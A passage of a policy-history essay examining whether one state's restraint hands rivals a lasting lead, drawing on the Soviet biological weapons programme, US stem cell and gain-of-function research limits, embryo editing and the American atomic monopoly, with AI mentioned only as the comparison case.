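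Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the revival to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young chemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov saw that Western scientists were learning to move genes between organisms and that the Soviet Union was falling further behind. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee urging it to apply the new methods to weapons. Former colleagues said he had little interest in weapons and wanted money for biology. A possibly apocryphal remark attributed to him is that the party would give nothing for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme and needed an answer for officers who thought it useless.

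The scientists wanted money, and would have wanted it whether or not the United States had stopped its programme. To persuade the generals, they argued that the Americans would turn genetic engineering into weapons. This would have been easier to believe if the United States had still been running an open programme. Soviet planners often copied American weapons, and Leitenberg found that nearly every line of research in the expanded Soviet programme followed something already visible in the American work before 1969. If Nixon had kept the American programme, the Soviet Union would probably have kept its own too.

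Other evidence supports Reynolds and Kopel, who argued that a ban raises the reward for cheating. Leitenberg's slides list "unilateral advantage" among the possible motives, since the Americans had ended their programme. Zilinskas reconstructs a similar military case, in which an enemy that did not know about the weapons could not prepare against them, so the Soviet Union might recover faster than the United States after a nuclear war. He also thinks the General Staff had China in mind, with its huge population and long border with the Soviet Union, where the two countries had fought in 1969. The expansion would also have suited Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. While improving relations with Washington, he reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that massive military programmes would continue and give the country the upper hand by the mid-1980s.

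The two explanations require opposite beliefs, since a leader who feared a secret American programme thought the Americans had not really stopped, while one who saw an opening thought they had. Different officials may well have believed different things. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth, but the KGB told scientists that the United States was still making the weapons. The documents that might settle the matter are still secret. The case is strong evidence that a rival may carry on when another state stops, but much weaker evidence that the Soviet Union expanded its programme because the United States stopped.

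### The false American messages

American officials had encouraged the belief that the United States was cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence to mislead Soviet scientists about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish".

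If Soviet leaders believed these messages about a programme that American officials had invented, the case is a poor test of what a rival does when another state stops, because those leaders would have thought the United States was continuing its programme.

Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and specialist on the Soviet Union, took this possibility seriously. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) described how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, passed on the false story. The Soviet leadership stepped up its biological work in January 1973. The magazine that published the article introduced it by asking whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". A writer quoted in Lobster's *Cold War Stories* made a stronger claim about a related operation, in which a US Army sergeant named Cassidy posed as a traitor for two decades.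 The writer thought the deception spurred the Soviets to develop deadlier agents and encouraged them to break the convention.

Leitenberg disagrees. None of the Central Committee papers he has from 1986 to 1992 mentions the American messages. Soviet intelligence might have been expected to look for a secret American weapons site, but it never found one. He also interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists from the programme, and concluded that the messages did not affect the decision.

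This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The papers date from at least fourteen years after the decision, and officials explaining an illegal programme to a new leader had little reason to revisit old intelligence reports. The Soviet state kept even senior officials ignorant of one another's secrets, so few people knew how the decision was made, and those Leitenberg interviewed may not have been among them. Leitenberg's book with Zilinskas was less dismissive. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the book called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief.

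The timing of the messages fits Garthoff's suspicion better than the 1973 date does. They reached Moscow between late 1969 and mid-1971, just when Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case. But Soviet belief in an extensive American programme was older. Zilinskas reports that Garthoff found a trace in the Soviet archives of a secret decree from August 1967 calling for Soviet preparations to match such a programme, which did exist at the time. Most likely, people who already wanted the expansion used the false messages to support their case, and would have found other support without them.

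The Americans would have had trouble proving their good faith even if they had never lied. In August 1972 they let a Soviet delegation led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visit former weapons buildings that they were turning over to cancer research. Petrovsky complained that the visit had been superficial. Showing visitors an empty laboratory does not prove that the work has stopped, because it could have moved elsewhere. Zilinskas says Soviet officials claimed that the Pentagon had handed the research to universities and private companies.

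### What the Soviet lead was worth

The Soviet Union did not have a strict monopoly on biological weapons. According to the US government, China had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, and North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. But the Soviet programme was by far the largest, and no other state is known to have used genetic engineering in this way. The United States, Britain, France and Canada had all ended their offensive programmes. If a long lead in a dangerous technology gives a state power over its rivals, the Soviet Union should have gained some.

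In 1990, after 18 years of genetic engineering, the Soviet Union's stored weapons still contained only conventional strains. The Ministry of Defence had been unenthusiastic about the 1971 decision and partly kept to the old methods. According to Leitenberg's slides, the new strains were tested and ready by 1990, when the programme ran out of time to stockpile them. Drexler feared a lag of a single day, but a Soviet lead of many years had not yet put a new weapon into service.

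The weapons also had limited range. The Soviet military had spray tanks for about twenty medium-range bombers, and cluster bombs for aircraft to drop, but neither could reach the continental United States except Alaska. Work on a biological warhead for the SS-18, an intercontinental missile, began in the 1970s and stalled, and the Soviets never tested one. Press reports have sometimes suggested otherwise. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) described a plan to follow nuclear strikes on American cities with waves of plague. Soviet scientists may have discussed such a plan, but the military could not have carried it out.

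The targets would have been Europe, China and NATO forces in and around Europe, so Washington's decision had exposed its allies more than the United States itself. A West German government would have found these facts less comforting than the American government did.

Secrecy further reduced the value of the weapons. Once the Soviet Union had signed the convention, it could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, so, as Zilinskas points out, it gave up whatever deterrence they might have provided. The weapons were useful only in a war, and most probably only in one that had already gone nuclear. Reynolds imagined outlaws using their monopoly against helpless victims, whereas the Soviet Union kept its monopoly secret and its potential victims had nuclear weapons.

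However, the programme harmed Soviet citizens. Smallpox virus escaped from an open-air test near the Aral Sea in the early 1970s and killed several people. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages. The authorities gave a false explanation for the outbreak for more than a decade.

These facts don't prove that the lead was harmless. No war came, so nobody learned how much damage the weapons could have done, and Zilinskas thinks that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack. Whether a state needs offensive research to prepare its defences is a separate dispute. The engineered strains were ready by 1990, so the lead might have mattered considerably more if the Soviet Union had lasted another ten years.

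Western governments could hardly have weighed any of this at the time because they knew so little. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s meagre and often of dubious value. American officials suspected that the Sverdlovsk outbreak came from a weapons plant and protested repeatedly, and in 1984 the US government formally reported Soviet violations to Congress. But they learned the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. A state that stops may therefore not know how far behind it is, which is a stronger reason for worry than what the Soviet weapons could do in 1990.

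### Why the United States could afford to stop

The United States lost little by giving up a weapon it did not expect to use, so its decision looks less like a gamble. Zilinskas reports that it ended its programme because it judged that biological weapons "lacked military usefulness". It also had a nuclear arsenal to deter any attack.

The sceptics in the Soviet Ministry of Defence held the same opinion for much the same reason. Zilinskas thinks the American decision may have strengthened their position. This view prevailed in Washington, but in Moscow it lost to a scientist who wanted laboratories and a general who wanted to save his programme, and the Politburo rarely questioned what the military asked for. The outcomes probably differed more because of who had influence in each capital than because of different assessments of the weapons.

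The Soviet record also supports the other American reason, which Joy cited, that rivals would copy the weapons. After the Second World War the American bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the wartime programme, published an article and a book about spreading disease through the air. Some Soviet scientists later said these publications were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. The Pentagon also published designs for its biological bomblets (small bombs packed inside a larger one) in reports from the 1960s and 1970s, and the Soviet military adapted one design almost directly.

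The Soviet programme had therefore relied partly on American work. When the United States stopped that work in 1969, the Soviet programme lost a source of ideas, but it could still use what had already been published, and American officials kept releasing old designs after weapons production ended. A state that gives up a technology to deny it to others also has to keep its existing research secret.

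The United States' reasons for giving up biological weapons limit how far the case can be compared with Reynolds's nanotechnology or with AI. A government that gave up a weapon or technology it believed to be decisive, with nothing to replace it, would be taking a much greater risk than the United States did. There is no known example of a state doing that with biological weapons.

### After the secret came out

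The Soviet programme continued after it was exposed. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up despite these protests.

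Leitenberg thinks military officials also deceived Gorbachev, since they habitually lied to him and the Politburo. Gorbachev was losing control of the country, and the American and British governments did not want to weaken him further. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, decreed its end and promised to dismiss the men who ran it, but left them in their posts. So when another state carries on with a programme, a ministry may be continuing it after the president has ordered it to stop.

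In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then insisted on settling definitions and procedures before any visit, and demanded access in return to American military medical laboratories overseas. The talks ended in 1996 without one visit to a Ministry of Defence laboratory. Funding worked better than the agreement, because American and European programmes that paid to convert the Biopreparat and agricultural sites to civilian work gained enough access to check on those sites. Leitenberg found that almost no weapons expertise or material spread from the Soviet programme to other countries.

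Three military laboratories remained closed to outsiders. In 2012 Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those that Russia should develop for the future, and Leitenberg told Congress two years later that he had seen no retraction. Russia now officially denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive biological weapons programme.

### Current accusations

In its compliance report of April 2025, the U.S. State Department (2025) assessed that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the convention. It concluded that Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme rather than dismantled it, and that the current programme can produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes. It pointed to continued renovation in 2024 at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons.

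The State Department made the same finding about North Korea, which joined the convention in 1987 and has filed none of the yearly declarations that members are supposed to make since 1990. It assessed that North Korea has a dedicated national programme, can produce agents for military use and can genetically engineer organisms. Its findings on two other countries were less definite:

- **China:** Military research on toxins raises concerns, and the United States cannot tell whether China ever eliminated its old programme.
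- **Iran:** It has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research, in the American view, but the State Department does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

These are the conclusions of one government, and much of the evidence behind them is secret. Independent researchers have been more cautious about Russia. Leitenberg said in 2014 that outsiders could not know whether the three closed laboratories were still doing offensive work. American accusations have also been wrong before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of making weapons from fungal toxins, but according to Leitenberg's slides, the Soviet programme produced none. However, the US government was right in 1984 when it accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, and the violations turned out to be much worse than it had reported.

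Russia in turn says that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine did military work. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the Russian Defence Ministry found support for this in material that the US Director of National Intelligence released in June 2026. The material included a map of laboratories that had studied the microbes behind plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public-health laboratories study those microbes too, so the map does not show that anyone was making weapons. Russia asked the UN Security Council for an investigation in 2022, but the Council rejected its draft resolution, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. The Soviet Union made dozens of similar false accusations during the Cold War, which is a reason to doubt the new one but does not establish whether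 it is true.

The Biological Weapons Convention had 189 members by November 2026 but no independent body to inspect them, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). Instead, members send in yearly declarations about their laboratories, and more than 110 did so in 2024. The declarations depend on members' honesty. Russia has regularly reported "nothing new to declare" and has never listed its military sites.

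The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes a permanent body to assess compliance. It would combine remote monitoring with limited visits, grade each country on a scale instead of passing or failing it, and allow countries to appeal. A scale suits this technology because the same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons. But even with American intelligence, the State Department finds it difficult to separate Iran's permitted medical research from work the treaty forbids, and inspectors would face the same difficulty with less information.

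## Whether rules push research abroad: stem cells, gain-of-function work and embryo editing

The Soviet weapons programme was secret, so nobody could count what it gained while the United States held back. Open research is easier to follow because scientists publish their results and name their institutions. Several groups have used these records to study whether American limits on stem cell research sent the work to other countries. Stem cells are not weapons, but no other case of displacement has been measured as well.

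### The American limit on stem cell money

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. To start a new line of cells that would keep dividing in the laboratory, scientists had to destroy a human embryo, which many Americans thought wrong.

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay only for research on stem cell lines that already existed. The limit, which lasted until March 2009, did not apply to private or state money, but scientists who used both federal and private money had to keep separate laboratories. Most of the approved lines were contaminated with mouse cells and had little medical value. Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden had looser rules than the United States, while Germany and Italy had stricter ones.

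The federal government made its first grants for embryonic stem cell research under Bush's policy. In 1995 Congress had barred federal money for research that destroyed embryos, and in 2000 the Clinton administration had invited applications but made no grants. How much Bush's policy harmed the research therefore depends on how much funding scientists would have received without it.

### Whether American research fell behind

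Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what would have happened without the policy by comparing human embryonic stem cells with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy did not affect RNA interference. Furman and colleagues took 16 important stem cell papers, from a list that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) drew up just before Bush's announcement, and 51 important papers on RNA interference. They then counted the later papers that cited each set, separating American from foreign authors. They attributed any fall in American output relative to foreign output that was common to both fields to the general spread of science, and only the additional fall in stem cells to the policy.

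Furman and colleagues found that American output was about 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect a gap. The shortfall was already 51% in 2001, although Bush did not announce the policy until August and papers usually appear six months to a year after a project starts. They attribute this early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but it might also mean that something other than the policy was reducing output.

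The recovery came mainly from scientists with money or foreign collaborators. The 25 leading American universities fell about 33% short on average and had almost fully recovered soon after 2003, while other American institutions fell 46% short and recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners dipped in 2001 and then held up. Harvard's stem cell institute, which opened in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments helped later, making their first research grants in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

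Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall loss. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published from 1999 to 2010 and credited each paper to every country where one of its authors worked. They compared each country's share of these papers with its share in other stem cell research and in RNA interference. They also classed 34 countries as having flexible rules on embryonic stem cells and ten as having constrained rules, under which the research was typically illegal.

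| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share of papers was at least as high in embryonic stem cell research as in the unrestricted fields. Countries with tight rules had less than half the share in stem cell research that they had in the other fields. Japan, for example, produced 4% of the embryonic stem cell papers and 10% of those on RNA interference. This suggests that a law against the work reduces a country's share of research much more than a government's refusal to pay for it. The comparison is rough, because Vakili and colleagues had to use judgement in sorting countries whose rules changed, and scientists in a country that outlaws embryo research may be less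 willing to do it even if it were legal.

Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, checked papers by hand and kept only those that reported experiments on the cells. Americans led 41.2% of this work from 2002 to 2006 and 41.6% from 2007 to 2011. Other scientists cited the American papers 12.6 times a year, against an average of 9.5 for all countries. Löser and colleagues conclude that American productivity did not decline relative to other countries. But both periods begin after Bush's announcement, so the steady share does not rule out a drop in 2001.

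### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of their total. Even a collapse in those years would barely change a share calculated over the whole period. Furman and colleagues looked at the early years separately and found the damage there.

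Timing does not fully explain the difference. Furman and colleagues found the American position at its worst in 2003, yet Löser and colleagues credit Americans with 14 of the world's 31 experimental papers (45%) that year. The results probably differ because the two studies counted different things. A paper can cite Thomson's discovery without using human embryonic stem cells, and Löser and colleagues left out reviews, commentaries and studies that used only material taken from the cells. The policy may have discouraged the wider field from building on the discovery while a few well-equipped laboratories kept working.

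They also disagree about the comparison. Löser and colleagues argue that RNA interference is a poor guide to how stem cell research would have developed, because any trained molecular biologist can use it, whereas embryonic stem cells are scarce, hard to keep alive and need special skills. They instead use stem cells made from ordinary adult cells as the comparison, since hardly any government restricted research on them. The American share of that research fell from 66.7% in 2008 to 48.6% in 2011, as other countries took it up. A pioneering country's share can therefore fall substantially even without restrictive rules.

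The older and broader field of stem cell research changed less. Luo and Matthews (2013), in *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*, found that nearly 60% of stem cell papers in 50 leading journals had American authors in both 2000 and 2010. The Chinese share rose from 0.41% to 4.61%. Most of this work used cells that Bush's policy did not cover.

### The step that the policy restricted

Bush's policy restricted the derivation of new stem cell lines most strictly, since federal money could not support it at all. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, therefore sorted 993 papers by topic. The American share of the whole field rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008. The American share of derivation papers fell from 25% to 13.89% in 2002–2005, then rose to 27.27%. Moon and Cho conclude that the United States almost lost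 its competence in derivation while the restriction was new.

These percentages are based on few papers. American scientists took part in two derivation papers in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third. Moon and Cho credited each paper to every country involved, so the 13.89% is five American credits out of 36. At the 30% share they held in the field as a whole, Americans would have had about 11. The shortfall was therefore roughly six papers, although Moon and Cho calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

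Collaboration with foreign researchers kept Americans active in the field. Only one of the five American papers from 2002–2005 had no foreign author. Over the whole period, 70% of American derivation papers had foreign co-authors, compared with 23% of American papers on RNA interference. By 2006–2008 Americans were again publishing derivation papers on their own, as state and private money became available.

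Vakili and colleagues found a similar shift inside the United States. States that began funding the research in 2005 or 2006 published more and more after 2007, while output fell in states that never funded it. California accounted for 30% of American papers.

The limit also encouraged other countries. Vakili and colleagues quote interviews by Dominique McMahon, who studied regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil. Several people in each country told her that the field was worth entering partly because the United States was reluctant to pursue it. This partly supports Reynolds and Kopel's claim that a ban raises the reward for carrying on, although the reward here was scientific prestige and perhaps new medicines.

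But the countries that gained most, such as Israel and Singapore, were not rivals of the United States. Those two each produced 4% of the papers on embryonic stem cells and 1% of those in the comparison fields. South Korea and Britain also did better in the restricted field. China had 6% of the embryonic stem cell papers, against 11% for other stem cells and 13% for RNA interference. Moon and Cho found China stronger in deriving the cell lines, with about 14% of the credits, but the policy did not make China dominant in the field.

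None of these studies followed individual scientists, so they cannot show whether American laboratories moved abroad or foreign ones simply grew. The limit they examined also applied only to funding, so the work stayed legal for anyone with other money. A ban would have closed the routes through which Americans recovered, and American research might then have done as poorly as research in countries with tight rules. Weapons research also differs, because an army would not let its scientists get round a rule at home by publishing with foreign partners.

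### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research changes a microbe so that it gains an ability, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. Scientists use it to learn which mutations to watch for and to develop drugs and vaccines, but an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. Gain-of-function research is much closer than stem cell research to the dangerous capabilities that worried Reynolds.

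The research that started the modern dispute over gain-of-function work was already international. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands reported mutations that let the H5N1 bird flu virus pass between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached similar results. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that the US government funded both projects. American funding rules could therefore apply to laboratories abroad, at least while they wanted American money.

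In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses in American laboratories, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered work that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It applied to every federal agency, so a scientist could not take a rejected project to another agency. An agency head could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a system for reviewing projects before funding them, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

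There is little evidence on whether the pause pushed work abroad. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on research that altered pathogens to strengthen or weaken them. About half had an author at an American institution. These figures cover the whole period, so they do not show whether the American share fell during the pause. They also include much work that the pause never covered, including experiments that weaken pathogens to make vaccines.

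Their other findings suggest that this research could easily move abroad. About 21% of the papers used serial passaging, in which researchers infect one animal or batch of cells after another and let the microbe evolve. This needs no gene-editing equipment, so a laboratory in almost any country with the right safety facilities could do it. Researchers often cannot predict whether an experiment will make a microbe more dangerous, so it is hard to write a rule that stops only the worrying work.

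### The American rules of 2025 and 2026

President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order that suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous" gain-of-function work and called for a permanent policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices, from May and June 2025, that told researchers how the agency would end or suspend such projects. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, were still suspended in September 2026. Critics doubted that the tuberculosis projects posed the kind of danger the order was meant to prevent, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

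The permanent policy came in July 2026. NIH's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), but it is still a limit on funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven results, such as making a microbe spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts. It bars federal funding for research that seeks or is likely to produce one of these results and could do serious harm to society. An independent board reviews borderline projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

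The policy applies to all pathogens, not only those that might cause a pandemic. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* (2026) reports that the government planned to put it into effect in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told Huxiu's source that the wording was so uncertain that it could prove too loose or too strict.

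The government seems to have considered that its prohibition could push research abroad. Federal money may not fund any life-science research in "countries of concern", and it may fund risky work in other countries only if officials judge the local safety rules good enough. So an American scientist can't avoid the prohibition by taking a federal grant to a foreign laboratory. The policy also encourages other countries to stop such work, whoever funds it.

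Privately funded research of this kind remains lawful, and according to the policy, Congress would have to pass a new law to stop all such research by Americans. But institutions that receive federal life-science money must report this privately funded work every year, which may make universities reluctant to host it. Private donors and foreign partners rescued American stem cell research, but they will probably be less help here. American scientists may therefore lose more ground than they did after 2001, while foreign laboratories funded by their own governments can continue as before.

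Rules that push this research abroad could harm the country that made them even if no state gains a weapon. A virus that escapes from a laboratory abroad can reach the United States within days. *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World* asks when the United States should support such experiments in countries with looser safety rules than its own. The new policy settles that question only for American funding. The rule could increase the risk of a pandemic if the work moves to a careless laboratory funded by another government, but it reduces that risk if the work stops because few governments want to pay for it. There is too little evidence from the earlier pause to tell which is more likely.

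### Editing human embryos

In heritable embryo editing, a doctor changes an embryo's DNA and places the embryo in a womb, so the child can pass the change on to descendants. One clinic can do this for one couple, so the practice can move abroad much more easily than a research field can.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment as dangerous and unnecessary, since doctors had safer ways to protect the girls from infection.

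Both the United States and China had rules against editing embryos for pregnancy when He Jiankui did it. In December 2015 Congress stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so, and it has repeatedly renewed that bar. Chinese guidelines had forbidden the practice since 2003, but with little threat of punishment. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. China then changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited embryo has risked prison, for up to seven years in the worst cases. In 2024 its science ministry issued ethical guidelines against clinical research of this kind.

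Something similar happened in Russia in 2019, when the biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos and the health ministry replied that it was too early. Neither China nor Russia tried to lead a field that the United States had closed to its own doctors. Unlike a weapon, an edited baby gives a state no power over its rivals, and the scandal embarrassed Beijing.

Private companies have more reason to look for a permissive country. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had considered places where embryo editing is legal, including the United Arab Emirates. The company says it will first study whether the technique is safe. Considering a location is weaker evidence than opening a clinic there, but it shows that investors take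 the option seriously.

The route had already worked in 2016, when the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy whose embryo contained DNA from three people. The technique was meant to keep him from inheriting a disease from his mother. American regulators had not allowed the procedure, so Zhang's team prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. The team needed only a willing clinic, which any country with loose rules might provide.

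### The recombinant DNA guidelines

The 1976 guidelines, which Reynolds praised as a success, are a better test of a rule that lets work continue. They required laboratories with NIH money to contain their engineered microbes, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Some American scientists did go abroad. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to try to clone the human insulin gene. Britain had its own controls, and the team went because it needed a high-containment laboratory that it could not get at home, not because it wanted looser rules. The attempt failed when rat DNA contaminated the experiment.

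The young Californian company Genentech and its partners were the first to produce the insulin that summer. They built the insulin genes chemically, which avoided the strictest precautions. The drug company Eli Lilly was selling the insulin in the United States by the end of 1982.

Local rules did not drive the biotechnology industry out of Cambridge, Massachusetts, either. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, and in 1977 it passed its own safety law. Biogen opened in the city in 1982, and Cambridge became one of the industry's main centres.

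Germany had a worse experience with slow approvals. The chemical company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin with engineered bacteria in Frankfurt, met years of legal and political opposition, and did not begin production until 1998. By then American companies were long established in the market.

The American guidelines put little burden on researchers, partly because NIH relaxed them from 1978 as experience suggested that most experiments were safer than people had feared. Britain and other leading countries adopted controls at about the same time, so few places offered both good laboratories and no rules. The case is therefore good evidence that a modest, adjustable safety rule need not drive research away, but weaker evidence about a strict rule that one country adopts alone.

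## Whether a head start becomes a lasting monopoly: nuclear weapons and cryptography

The US monopoly on the atomic bomb is the best evidence on whether a lead in a decisive weapon can last as long as Reynolds's argument requires. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and no other state had one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

### Why the American monopoly lasted four years

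The end of the American nuclear monopoly shocked Washington, but it came roughly when scientists had predicted. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls that most American atomic scientists had estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb. Many officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and most thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward.

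Espionage helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, described the plutonium bomb in detail to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design. The Soviet Union had other sources too. A physicist quoted in *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of excerpts from a history of the hydrogen bomb, found about 10,000 pages of mostly American secret reports in the safes of the Soviet secret police. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) estimate in *The H-Bomb* that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union one year or perhaps two.

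Soviet physicists could use the stolen reports because they already knew the subject. In 1941 two of them had used a paper openly published by a physicist in Britain to help calculate that a bomb needed about ten kilograms of uranium. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the physicists could have built one without the spies, though more slowly.

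Hiroshima mattered at least as much, because it proved to Stalin that the bomb worked. In May 1945 the leaders of the Soviet project had asked for only about 400 more people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. About half of them were looking for uranium or mining it.

Uranium was the one thing the Americans might have been able to withhold. They removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to come under Soviet control. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, claimed the United States controlled some 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. But he was counting only known deposits, and few people had searched hard for others. Soviet searchers found 100 tons of oxide hidden in a German town, which saved them a year on their first reactor,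 and in 1946 they found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany.

The hidden oxide saved a year, and Fuchs saved one or two. If those savings add together, the monopoly might have lasted six or seven years without them. They may overlap, though, because a project that lacked uranium could not have made full use of the stolen design.

### What the monopoly bought

While it had a monopoly, the United States used nuclear weapons in war only against Japan, which surrendered within days of the second bomb. Historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, because the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in the same week.

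The monopoly gained the United States much less against the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped to use the bomb to put political pressure on Moscow. According to Holloway's interview, Stalin expected this and decided to look tough, because he thought giving way once would invite more threats. He saw the United States sending its soldiers home and did not expect it to attack. While only the United States had the bomb, communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin.

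The Americans also had few bombs, only about fifty in 1948. A later study at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov judged that even the 1,000 or so fission bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, eight years after its monopoly ended, the United States had thousands of weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

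Some Americans could have argued for attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) observes that the West was not inclined to use its head start for risky expansion, let alone preventive war.

*Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) examines why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. Its cases are Iraq's confrontations with the United States, Egypt's wars with Israel in 1969–70 and 1973, China's clashes with the United States in the 1950s, and the early Soviet-American disputes, which never led to war. Avey argues that using nuclear weapons has such serious drawbacks that weaker opponents have room to act. Alexander Lanoszka, in a review quoted in Cameron's *Non-Nuclear vs Nuclear Adversaries*, explains that the balance of non-nuclear forces matters most. A nuclear state that can defend its vital interests with non-nuclear forces doesn't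 need to use the bomb, and its opponent can count on that.

Unlike Saddam Hussein, Stalin had an army so strong in Europe that the United States might have had no way to stop an invasion except with atomic bombs. By Avey's reasoning, the American monopoly would have done most to deter an invasion of Western Europe. But Holloway thinks Stalin did not want a war for another twenty or thirty years, so there may have been no planned invasion for the bomb to deter.

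Nuclear weapons may be a poor guide to other monopolies, though. A state can't occupy a country with atomic bombs, but Drexler thought it could with replicators or advanced AI. If the holder of a weapon could use it precisely and cheaply, its opponents would have less freedom to act than Egypt or China did.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

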